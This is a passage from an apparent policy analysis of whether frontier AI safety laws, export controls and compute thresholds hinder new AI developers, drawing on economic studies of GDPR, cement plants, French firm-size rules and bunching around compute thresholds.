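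The November rule will eventually allow a more direct test. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. If the usual gap is about six months, a major successor to Kimi K3 would be due around January 2027 at the old pace and no earlier than July 2027 at the new one. The forecast depends on a complete loss of access, which licences or poor enforcement may prevent. Researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as a major release, since Moonshot had already released Kimi K3.1 Pro by November.

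### Should the controls count as regulation?

The answer to "how much does regulation hinder entry?" changes greatly with what the word includes.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main route to entry | A safety duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Compliance cost | Yes |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, for two models | Lost customers, restricted foreign staff | No, a licence requirement with a safety motive |
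| Request about GPT-5.6 | Nobody, legally | Delay | No |
| Chip export controls | Mainly chip sellers | Scarcer computing power | No |

In the invented example used earlier for the Shapley method, a newcomer's chance of success fell by 35 percentage points, 7.5 of them due to safety rules and 27.5 to costs. Suppose the newcomer is Chinese and export controls are responsible for 15 of the 27.5 points. Regulation's share of the fall then depends on whether export controls count as regulation. If only safety rules count, the share is 7.5 out of 35, or 21%. If any law counts, it is 22.5 out of 35, or 64%.

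Both definitions are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to repeal SB 53 needs the narrow one, because repeal would not give Chinese developers any more chips. Someone asking how much governments affect who develops frontier AI needs the wide one. It is a mistake to attribute the effect of all government action to safety law, or to treat computing power as a pure market cost and conclude that government hardly matters.

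The controls may also raise the compute barrier in China while lowering it in the United States. If chips that would have gone to China become available to other buyers, American newcomers may find computing power a little cheaper or easier to get. Averaging across the two countries would then hide both effects.

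## How have researchers separated regulation from other causes in other industries?

Economists have tried to separate regulation from other causes in older industries. They have asked whether Europe's data protection law drove out small technology companies, whether American clean-air rules stopped firms from building cement plants, and whether federal regulation explains why Americans start fewer businesses. How well they could isolate the effect of regulation depended largely on the four conditions in the table, and frontier AI is a hard case on nearly all of them.

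| Condition | Data protection | Cement | US industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units to compare | Over 27,000 websites; 4.1 million apps | 23 regional markets | 75 industries | A few dozen laboratories in one world market |
| Who has the duties | Nearly everyone who handles Europeans' personal data | All major polluters, with extra duties for new plants | Depends on the industry | Developers above a size threshold |
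| Technology | Changed little in the weeks around the start date | Stable for decades | Mixed | Cost of the largest training runs grows about 2.4-fold a year |
| Other costs measured apart from the rule | No | Yes, from production data | No | Only for a few companies |

### Europe's data protection law

The EU enacted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, but the law didn't take effect until May 2018. Because it began applying to a vast number of websites, apps and companies on the same day, researchers could look for a sudden change at a time when little else was changing.

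Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%. Concentration among the vendors also rose. A slow trend, such as the growth of the largest advertising companies, can't explain such a sudden fall.

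But concentration can rise even when no firm is kept out of the market. In a hypothetical market, one large vendor serves 600 websites and four small ones serve 100 each. If the large vendor loses 5% of its websites and each small one loses 30%, total use falls by 15%, from 1,000 to 850. The large vendor's share rises from 60% to 67%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises from 4,000 to about 4,770, although no vendor has entered or left. The study is therefore evidence that a rule can move customers towards larger suppliers, which would eventually discourage entry. Frontier AI laws put few duties on a developer's customers, so those customers have less reason to react this way.

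Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied entry itself in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to release them, the law reduces both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

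Within weeks, two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), objected in *Response* that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the number of exits. If Google had removed abandoned apps that spring, for example, those removals would look like exits caused by the GDPR. A sample of millions does not help here, because all the apps were in one store and a change in the store's policy could affect all of them at once.

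*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, is the GDPR study closest to the question of AI entry. It compares venture investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in those in the United States and the rest of the world. The data, described in Competition Policy International, cover deals from 2014 to 2019, including more than two years before the law's enactment and a year and a half after it took effect. Once the law was in effect, European companies got fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The losses were largest for newer companies, those that depended on data and those that sold to consumers.

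Investors reacted much less to the GDPR between 2016 and 2018, although they already knew it was coming. Perhaps they could not judge its cost until companies had to comply, or perhaps something else hurt European startups in 2018. If investors in AI behave the same way, researchers can infer little from steady funding after California enacted SB 53 about how investors will react once regulators start imposing fines.

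A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also found that American investors led European funding rounds less often and were less often the sole investor. A lead investor evaluates the company and organises the round, so a startup that loses one can lose more than that investor's money. A laboratory that needs a billion dollars is especially vulnerable, since few European funds are large enough to lead the round instead. An estimate of the laboratory's compliance costs would not include these effects on its funding.

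The large samples behind these studies are the condition that fails most clearly for frontier AI. In the invented example used earlier for the Shapley method, safety rules cut a newcomer's chance of success from 10% to 5% when costs are high. A standard formula gives the number of would-be entrants a researcher needs in each group, with and without the rules, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level:

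n = 7.84 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

Radical Ventures counts just over 40 new research-led laboratories, and some of them don't plan to build a general-purpose model. With so few cases, comparing success rates would probably not reveal the effect of safety rules, even if they halved a newcomer's chances.

The GDPR also applied to small companies from their first European user, whereas the American frontier laws impose their fuller duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so one would expect the GDPR to have hurt small companies more. But a size limit lets researchers compare firms on either side of it, as economists have done with French firms that have about 50 employees.

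### Cement plants and the Clean Air Act

Making Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete, requires an enormous kiln, so a new plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Transport is so expensive that most producers sell locally, and the median American regional market has four firms. Cement is more like frontier AI than apps are, because only a few firms compete and each must spend a great deal before its first sale.

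The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required all major polluters to get operating permits. New plants also needed a separate environmental certification, which industry sources expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. The amendments called for new emission limits, but the Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to finalise them. The law therefore made it more expensive to open a plant but hardly changed the cost of running one.

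Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied the effect with plant records from 1980 to 1998. Firms entered regional markets 15 times before the amendments and four times afterwards. That is a large fall even allowing for the shorter second period, but a count cannot explain it. Nobody had recorded what each entrant spent on land, permits and waiting, or what deterred the firms that stayed out. Ryan inferred these costs with a structural model, a set of equations for how firms make decisions. The model works backwards from what firms did to the costs that would make their choices sensible:

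1. **Demand.** Ryan estimated from regional prices and sales that customers buy about 3% less cement when the price rises by 1%. To isolate the effect of price, Ryan used differences in fuel, electricity and labour costs, which change the price of cement but not how much of it builders want.
2. **Running costs.** Next, Ryan searched for the production costs that best explained how much each plant made. They came to about $32 a ton, with no statistically significant change after 1990.
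3. **Behaviour.** Ryan then estimated how likely firms were to enter, leave or expand, given their own capacity and their rivals', before and after 1990. This step describes what firms did without explaining it.
4. **Costs of expanding and closing.** The model assumes that firms acted in their own interest. Ryan simulated 1,250 slightly different strategies and looked for the costs that left firms with the least to gain from switching to any of them.
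5. **Entry costs.** With profits and the other costs in hand, Ryan could simulate what a new plant would be worth in a given market. If a plant would have been very valuable and firms still rarely built one, entry must have been expensive.

The last step assumes that each potential entrant faces its own entry cost, drawn from a bell curve, and enters if the cost is below the value of the plant. Leaving out a small fixed cost of investment, the chance of entry is:

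P(entry) = Φ((V − μ) ÷ σ)

Ryan estimated that the average cost of entering the US cement industry rose 22% after the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, from $183 million to $223 million, with a standard deviation of about $100 million in both periods. If entry costs follow a bell curve and a firm enters when a plant is worth more than its entry cost, the chance of entry for a plant worth $50 million falls from 9.6% to 3.8%. In this example, the 22% rise in average cost reduces entry by 60% because only the few firms with unusually low costs would have entered even before the amendments.

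The same formula helps to judge the argument that compliance costs are too small to matter in AI. If the average cost before 1990 had risen by 5%, the chance of entry would have fallen from 9.6% to about 8.2%, a loss of roughly one entrant in seven. A rise of 0.15%, which matches the highest estimate of AI paperwork and testing costs as a share of a funding round, would have lowered the chance by about 0.05 percentage points. The bell curve used for cement may not fit AI, but in both industries the marginal firm matters more than the average one, and a very small added cost would have little effect on entry.

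Ryan then simulated a typical market for 200 years under the old and new entry costs, starting with two established firms and two potential entrants. The number of years with four active firms fell from about 132 to 78, and the average price rose from $66.82 to $68.36 a ton. Customers lost about $63 million in present value, while the largest established firm gained about $33 million. Extending this result to all 27 markets gives a net loss of at least $810 million, before counting any benefit from cleaner air. These figures are imprecise. The standard error on the large firm's gain is $19 million, so the gain is not quite statistically distinguishable from zero.

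In Ryan's simulation, the largest firm is better off even after paying for its permit, because it has fewer rivals. A study of running costs alone would have found that plants cost about as much to run as before, added a permit bill of $5 million to $10 million, and concluded that the law made established firms slightly worse off. An audit of what SB 53 costs OpenAI or Anthropic would likewise miss any benefit they got from facing fewer competitors.

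However, the estimated increase in entry costs, a little over $40 million, is at least four times what the industry expected certification to cost. Delay and legal uncertainty might explain the rest. But the amendments applied to every American cement market, so Ryan had no unaffected group for comparison, and the estimate also includes anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990. One possibility is imports, which nearly doubled between 1990 and 1998. Ryan notes that firms chose to import instead of building, although imports mattered little in most regional markets. The estimate is also imprecise, and is consistent with a rise of anywhere from about $2 million to $85 million.

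Later work questioned two of the model's assumptions. One is that firms in the same circumstances behave alike in every market, which the model assumes because Ryan had too few years of data to study each of the 23 markets separately and pooled them instead. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016) tested this assumption in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*. Two of their four tests rejected it for the years before 1990, and the evidence against it was weaker for the years after. When they grouped markets by population, the clearest rejections came from the large ones. If firms did behave differently across markets, step 3 produces an average that may not describe any actual market, and the costs inferred from it are unreliable. Otsu and colleagues call their results suggestive because the sample is small.

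Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, point to a more general problem. Data on entry and exit cannot separate the cost of entering, the yearly fixed cost of staying open and the money a firm recovers when it closes. Researchers get round this by setting one of the three to zero, and Ryan chose the yearly fixed cost. Ryan's model values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so a yearly cost of $4 million deters a newcomer about as much as a single payment of $40 million:

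$4 million ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $40 million

The new permits required regular reporting and monitoring, so part of the apparent rise in entry costs may be a rise in yearly costs. That would matter for the claim that incumbents gained, because incumbents pay yearly costs too. AI laws also combine one-off work, such as writing a safety framework, with yearly reports and audits, so it would be just as hard to separate the two kinds of cost in a structural model of AI entry. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that such models can still simulate the effect of adding a known amount to one of the costs. A reliable figure for a newcomer's compliance costs would therefore be valuable even if the other costs remained uncertain.

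Ryan could estimate the value of a new plant because existing plants used similar technology and earned fairly predictable profits. A new AI laboratory's value depends on models that nobody has trained yet and prices that may fall by more than half in a quarter. Without a good estimate of that value, a researcher who sees little entry cannot tell whether entering is too expensive or investors expect too little profit. Other costs also change too fast for a researcher to isolate the effect of regulation. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of the largest training runs rises by 22% in less than three months, which matches the entire estimated increase in cement entry costs.

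Ryan also assumes that firms expected the amendments to be permanent. That would be a poor assumption for the New York and Illinois laws while Congress is debating whether to override them.

### New businesses across the US economy

New establishments fell from 13.7% of American business establishments in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. Federal regulation grew over the same period, and *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) tests whether that growth caused the decline. It uses RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each passage affects. By this measure, waste management is more than ten times as regulated as courier services.

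They compared 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 with this equation, simplified here:

Startup rate = β × log(regulation) + industry effect + year effect

As in difference-in-differences, the two effects remove lasting differences between industries and shocks common to all of them, so β measures whether new businesses became rarer where regulation grew faster. The estimate of β was 0.66 with a standard error of 1.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Critics of regulation would predict a negative β. Goldschlag and Tabarrok also allowed for delays of up to two years, separated general rules from industry-specific ones, and counted regulation of an industry's suppliers and customers. None of these changes produced a significant negative effect on startups. The decline occurred in both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

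The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about −1.4 to 2.7, so doubling an industry's regulation could lower its startup rate by about one percentage point, from an average of 10.6%, or raise it by nearly two. The estimate also leaves out any damage that regulation did equally to every industry, because the year effect removes it. The data count establishments rather than firms, so a new branch of an old company counts as a startup. The rates for new firms and new establishments move closely together in the economy as a whole, but the difference is essential in frontier AI, where a new Google laboratory would count as a startup without adding a competitor to Google.

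Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked whether new firms still enter industries where profits are high. In NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, Philippon explains that economic theory predicts more entry where Tobin's q, the ratio of companies' market value to their book value, is high. He and Gutiérrez call the breakdown of this pattern in the US during the 2000s "the failure of free entry", and they blame it on rising entry costs and regulation increasingly captured by large firms. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that large regulatory changes after 2000 were systematically followed by higher profits for incumbents, and that regulation was particularly harmful to small firms when combined with lobbying.

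Both studies could be right about their data, as this invented example shows. Suppose regulation doubles in two industries.

| | Entry rate, low-profit industry | Entry rate, high-profit industry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| After | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Researchers find no fall in the average entry rate, but they do find that entering firms no longer favour profitable industries, so the answer can depend on which question they ask. Goldschlag and Tabarrok sought the net effect of all federal regulation, in which rules that helped newcomers could offset rules that hurt them. Gutiérrez and Philippon let the effect vary over time and with lobbying, so they could find harm in one period or group that disappears in the overall average.

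Gutiérrez and Philippon's interpretation is harder to establish than the pattern they found, because companies probably lobby most where the most money is at stake, and legislators may regulate industries that are already growing more profitable. *Entry Costs and the Macroeconomy* (Gutiérrez, Jones and Philippon, 2019) uses a structural model to infer changes in entry costs from share prices, much as Ryan used plant records. It concludes that entry costs have risen and that weaker competition has lowered consumption by 5% to 10%. The inferred changes correlate with separate measures of entry regulation, but also with measures of mergers and acquisitions, so these correlations do not show how much of the increase regulation caused.

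Neither approach transfers easily to frontier AI. RegData covers federal regulations, so it would miss California's SB 53, and a word count would give a duty to publish a document the same weight as a duty to get a licence. Testing whether entry follows profits is more promising because it does not need a law's start date. The rush of money into new laboratories suggests that entry follows expected profits at the founding stage. Entry does not yet follow them at the last stage, but the test cannot show whether this is due to a legal obstacle or a shortage of chips or time.

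### What is plausible for AI

The cement study makes it plausible that a safety law could deter more entrants than its paperwork alone would, and that incumbents could profit from the law even though they pay to comply with it. The GDPR studies add that investors may react late and that customers may move to larger suppliers. The evidence from 75 American industries is a reason not to assume that regulation is the cause whenever it grows as entry falls. None of this shows that frontier AI laws have reduced entry, and the analogy is weakest for the American state laws, which spare most newcomers the kind of duties that the GDPR and the Clean Air Act imposed on new firms.

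Europe's AI Act is a closer match because it has no revenue test and, like the cement rules, sets stricter requirements for new products than for old ones for a time. But this advantage for old products will fade sooner in AI, because developers replace models far more often than cement companies replace kilns.

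## Could the thresholds and start dates of these laws reveal an effect?

A law that applies only above a certain size gives firms a reason to stay just below it. If enough of them do, a count of firms by size will show unusually many just under the threshold and unusually few just over it. Economists call this bunching and use it to estimate how much firms expect a rule to cost, because a firm that gives up growth to avoid a rule must think the rule would cost more than the growth is worth. The laws on frontier developers have three such thresholds: 10^25 FLOP of training compute in Europe, 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and Illinois, and $500 million in annual revenue in the same three states.

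### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the government monthly details of employment contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records to count French manufacturing firms by size and found a sharp drop in the number of firms between 49 and 50 employees. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* shows that there is no such drop at 50 among American firms.

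To turn the pattern into a cost, Garicano and colleagues look for the firm that is indifferent between staying small and growing:

Profit with 49 employees = best profit with more employees − cost of the rules

They assume that without the rules the number of firms would fall with size in a straight line on logarithmic scales. The actual number drops below that line just above 50 employees, and from about 59 it follows the same slope at a lower level. From the gap and the lower level, they estimate that the rules impose a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on wages, or about €13,900 a year for a firm with 59 employees. In accounting data, the extra profit from growing from 49 to 59 employees is about €13,500, close to that cost, as one would expect if a firm choosing between the two sizes is indifferent.

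The estimated loss to the whole economy is much larger, at 3.4% of GDP, mostly because French wages don't fall enough to offset the cost, so unemployment rises. Small firms gain in this model because they avoid the duties and pay slightly lower wages, so the rules lead more people to start them.

The spike appears in tax records, where employers report their own number of employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, later recalculated that number from payroll records, which are harder to falsify, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that reported too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. About 25% of firms with a reported size just below 50 had a works council or were trying to elect one, compared with 60% of those just above it. Many firms apparently grew past 50 employees but reported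 fewer and avoided setting up a works council.

Garicano and colleagues had considered false reporting and doubted that it explained much, because France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and investment and hours per worker also rose just below the threshold, as they would if firms were finding ways to grow without hiring. They obtained similar costs from payroll data, because their estimate depends more on the lower number of large firms than on the spike. But Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared firms on either side of the threshold and found signs that it had only limited effects on their performance or growth. The spike is therefore good evidence that firms disliked the duties, but weaker evidence that they stayed small to avoid them. AI developers also calculate their own training compute, so the same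 doubt would apply to the figures they report.

Estimating a cost from a spike requires further assumptions. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) distinguishes a kink, where the marginal cost rises, from a notch, where the total cost jumps. Researchers can identify the size of firms' response from a notch, but with a kink they need assumptions about what firms would otherwise have chosen. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) shows that weaker assumptions give a range instead of a single figure. The AI laws mostly create notches, because a developer takes on a whole set of duties at once.

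### What avoidance would look like in AI

| Line | Who has most reason to stay below it | Sign of avoidance | Another explanation for the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Smaller developers with European customers | Training runs just under 10^25 | Small models are cheaper to run |
| 10^26 FLOP (three US states) | Large companies that have never trained such a model | A first big run just under 10^26 | Limited chips or a round-number budget |
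| $500 million in revenue (same states) | Independent developers already above 10^26 | Annual revenue just under the line, or sales moved from December to January | A weak year |

The compute threshold in the American state laws gives OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to limit the size of a training run, since each has already crossed it and most of the duties apply to the developer as a whole. Any effect is therefore most likely to appear in each developer's first large run, which leaves one observation per company. In Europe the fuller duties depend on the individual model, so even an established developer could avoid some compliance work by keeping a cheap model below the threshold there.

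A developer loses little by staying under a compute threshold if its planned run is only slightly too big. Cutting a run from 1.25 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP raises the part of the model's loss that more compute could remove by only about 3.5%, according to the formula Gundlach and colleagues use. It also saves about $17 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's prices. If developers planning runs just over the threshold expected the law to be a heavy burden, some would probably make that cut. A smooth distribution of first runs around 10^26 FLOP would suggest that they did not think the duties were worth avoiding.

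Revenue is more expensive to give up. Suppose a company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. It would give up at most $566,000 in sales to avoid $283,000 of paperwork, the highest of Rinehart's estimates for New York's bill. Only companies heading for sales between $500 million and about $500.6 million would hold back to stay under the threshold. If companies heading for $540 million also held back, that would imply they expected the law to cost them about $20 million a year. Bunching just below $500 million could test the published estimates of compliance costs, and it would also reflect costs that a count of working hours leaves out, such as delay and legal risk.

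A company could also lower its reported revenue without selling less. It might delay a December contract until January or, when selling through a cloud provider, record only its own share of the customer's payment. Moving sales to a subsidiary would not help, because the states count affiliates' revenue.

Fast growth makes the revenue test weak. If a company's revenue triples every year, there is only about a 10% chance that any of its annual totals will fall between $450 million and $500 million. Among ten such companies, about one would land there by chance. Private companies also don't have to publish their revenue, so outsiders may not know which company it was.

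### Model counts near the lines

Epoch AI has listed 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It gives compute estimates for 25 of them. Six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, where there would be a gap if developers were avoiding it. Four are between 5.0 and 6.4 × 10^25. Only two are above the American threshold: Claude Opus 4 at roughly 1.5 × 10^26 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26.

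All these models predate the European duties and SB 53, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test. They do give some evidence about whether developers limited training compute in anticipation of the rules. European legislators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and several developers later finished models slightly above it when a small cut in compute would have kept them under.

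The same list could give a false impression of bunching just below the threshold, because Epoch AI was searching for models that might be above it. It collected the doubtful cases and ignored thousands of smaller models. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but that it cannot rule out being above. A plot of those 22 models just under the line and six just over it would show a large spike below the line.

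A single assumption can also move a model across the threshold. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI recorded the model at 10^25 FLOP, assuming that it had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperformed. That assumption is reasonable for a list of large models, but it would invalidate a study of which developers stopped just below the threshold.

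When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be estimated at 2 × 10^25. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an average error of that size implies a standard deviation of about 1. Garicano and colleagues show that with a standard deviation of 0.5, the distortion among French firms would be almost impossible to see. Avoidance in AI would therefore have to involve much larger cuts than in France to show up in such data. Only nine of the 33 models have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates.

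The best test case since the European duties began is Thinking Machines' Inkling, whose main training run took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on 40.6 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion would have brought that run down to the 10^25 threshold, and a slightly larger cut would have left room for later training. Apparently the company either did not consider the duties or did not think avoiding them was worth making the run about 10% smaller.

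The sample should grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. But if a dozen developers train those 200 models, a researcher studying each developer's first crossing would still have only a dozen cases. The distribution of training compute is also shifting. The forecast assumes that the compute of the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a cluster of models just below a threshold one year would be above it the next even if the law stayed the same. In the French study, by contrast, the distribution of firm sizes stayed much the same from year to year.

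### What counts as training compute

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the first stage of training a model, 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and 5 × 10^25 on a separate "teacher" model whose answers it uses to train the main one. If only the first stage counts, the main model is below the American threshold. Including reinforcement learning puts it above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26, and including the teacher as well brings the total to 1.6 × 10^26.

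Experts disagree about what should count toward the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, report that the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines would count teacher models used for distillation, while a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would leave them out. They side with the Commission, citing DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted training cost of $6 million excludes a stronger DeepSeek model that helped to train it. California's SB 53 adds retraining to the total, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), so it covers at least some later training.

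A developer can also get below a compute threshold without making its model weaker. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model answers questions can usually replace about 99% of its training compute. A model with an official count of 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore be as capable as one trained from scratch with far more.

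A developer might report training compute just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold while using more, much as a French firm might report 49 employees while employing 55 to avoid rules that apply at 50. A researcher who finds a spike just below 10^25 should check whether test scores cluster too. If only compute clusters, developers have probably changed how they train models or report compute, rather than settling for less capable models.

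Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can swap one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write text, which requires no computing, or generate the text with a model, which costs less but uses a lot of compute. New York's original bill had both kinds of threshold, but its cost threshold counted only computing costs, so it would not have caught a developer that replaced compute with other spending.

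In Europe, developers have less to gain from keeping a model just below the threshold because the AI Office can designate or exempt individual models. The Commission can also change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. A developer that expects the threshold to rise has little reason to shrink a model this year.

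If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would create a good comparison, because models between the old and new thresholds would lose the fuller duties while larger ones kept them. A researcher could check whether European releases of models in that range speed up, or whether new developers building them raise money more easily. The French and German lobbying would complicate the study, since the governments most eager for the change might also be subsidising the firms that benefit.

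### Why bunching does not measure exclusion

A developer that avoids a rule by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has already found investors, hired researchers and trained a large model, so the rule has not kept it out of the industry.

A company that stops just below the American threshold has probably not given up a place among the leaders. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Matching them from scratch takes about ten times the compute set by the American threshold. A company aiming to match them would give up too much by stopping there, just as a French firm that could profitably employ 500 people wouldn't stop at 49. Firms bunch just below a threshold when they would otherwise have ended up slightly above it.

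Founders who never start a company have no training runs to count. If investors refuse to fund any newcomer because of the law, the missing runs are spread over every size those newcomers would have chosen, and the distribution near the threshold may look smooth. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) shows that decisions to stay out can also distort the estimate of bunching. Marx recommends following the same organisations over time, and finds that the standard method overestimated bunching among charities.

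Neither a lack of bunching nor a large spike would therefore settle the entrenchment claim. The French study found fewer large firms at every size above the threshold, which is closer to the effect that critics of AI law have in mind. But that finding depends on knowing how many large firms there would have been without the regulation, and nobody knows the equivalent number for frontier developers.

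### The steps due in 2027 and 2028

New York's law and the first Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027, but any developer that sells in all three states will already have done much of the work for California's SB 53. Comparing developers before and after that date can show the cost of the extra duties, such as faster incident reports and payments towards the regulator's budget. There is no natural control group, because a frontier developer that sells in California but not in New York would be very unusual.

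The European transition ends on 2 August 2027, when models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply. If compliance is expensive, developers will withdraw some of these models from Europe and keep selling them elsewhere. A researcher could compare withdrawal dates for the same model in the EU and the US. This rules out the ordinary reasons for retiring a model, such as age and falling demand, as long as those are the same in both places. The comparison measures the cost of keeping a product on sale, so it provides little evidence about newcomers, which have no such products.

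The Illinois audits, due from 1 January 2028, offer the sharpest comparison, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must have them. But with perhaps one or two developers near that line, a regression discontinuity, the method economists often use to compare organisations just above a line with those just below it, would not be very convincing. The method also assumes that mostly luck decided which side each organisation landed on, so a researcher would first have to check whether companies had bunched just below the line, and so few developers would make that check unconvincing too. It would be more practical to follow each developer for a year before and after it crosses the line.

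Investors can react to all these start dates years in advance, so the dates are better for measuring compliance costs than for measuring entry.

Federal pre-emption would also make it possible to test the effect of removing rules. If safety rules are holding newcomers back, their funding should rise within months of the rules being lifted. Congress could suspend all three state laws at once, whereas striking down one would change little while two similar ones remained. Developers that sell only in America would then lose most of their frontier duties, while those with many European customers would keep the European ones. If the first group began to raise money more easily than the second, and the gap had not already been growing, that would be evidence that the state rules had mattered.

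What replaces the state laws matters just as much. The draft Great American AI Act would impose similar duties at the same $500 million line, so funding might rise only because companies no longer had to deal with several regulators, not because safety rules had been eased. A federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would instead cover American developers too small for the state laws, and those already meeting Europe's duties at 10^25 could serve as a rough comparison group. Sacks argued that such a threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge.

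### Records to start keeping now

Researchers will need to know what developers did before each date, and few companies will reconstruct it accurately afterwards. Developers could record their compliance spending by task: writing the framework, testing, security, reports, audits and legal advice. They should also note at the time whether they would have done each task without the law. Casper and colleagues propose similar itemised reports for compute, in which a developer lists each activity, explains how it made its estimate and states what it left out. Those reports could settle whether a run really used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, though they would also give regulators sensitive information.

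Failed funding rounds are probably the most valuable missing evidence about entry, because the companies that succeed are the ones the barriers didn't stop. Venture capital firms could give researchers the notes they wrote when they turned a lab down, with names removed. Notes written at the time are more reliable than an interview two years later, when the founder may prefer to blame a law rather than a weak team. Researchers should also ask what would have changed the decision, since SB 53 didn't deter an investor who mentions it but would have refused anyway.

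To hold the cost of chips constant, researchers need suppliers' quotes as well as published prices. Useful records would include the number of chips, contract length, deposit, delivery date and any refusal to supply. If a new laboratory and an established one asked for the same capacity in the same month, the difference between their quotes would directly show part of the newcomer's disadvantage. Without such records, researchers could wrongly attribute a nine-month delay in getting chips to legal compliance.

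Release dates are easier to collect, but the data should list them separately for each jurisdiction, along with the date the model was ready. European releases can be late for many reasons, so developers should record the reason when they decide to delay one. Regulators could also publish how long their own requests took.

### A power example

Suppose researchers collect all this and follow 20 well-funded laboratories. Ten must meet the full duties of a safety law and ten similar ones do not. After several years, two of the covered laboratories and six of the uncovered ones have reached the frontier. The law seems to have cut the share that reach the frontier from 60% to 20%.

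Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. It takes the eight successes as given and supposes that the law made no difference. There are 125,970 ways to choose which eight of the 20 laboratories succeed. In 10,695 of them, the covered group has two successes or fewer, and in another 10,695 it has six or more:

p = (10,695 + 10,695) ÷ 125,970 ≈ 0.17

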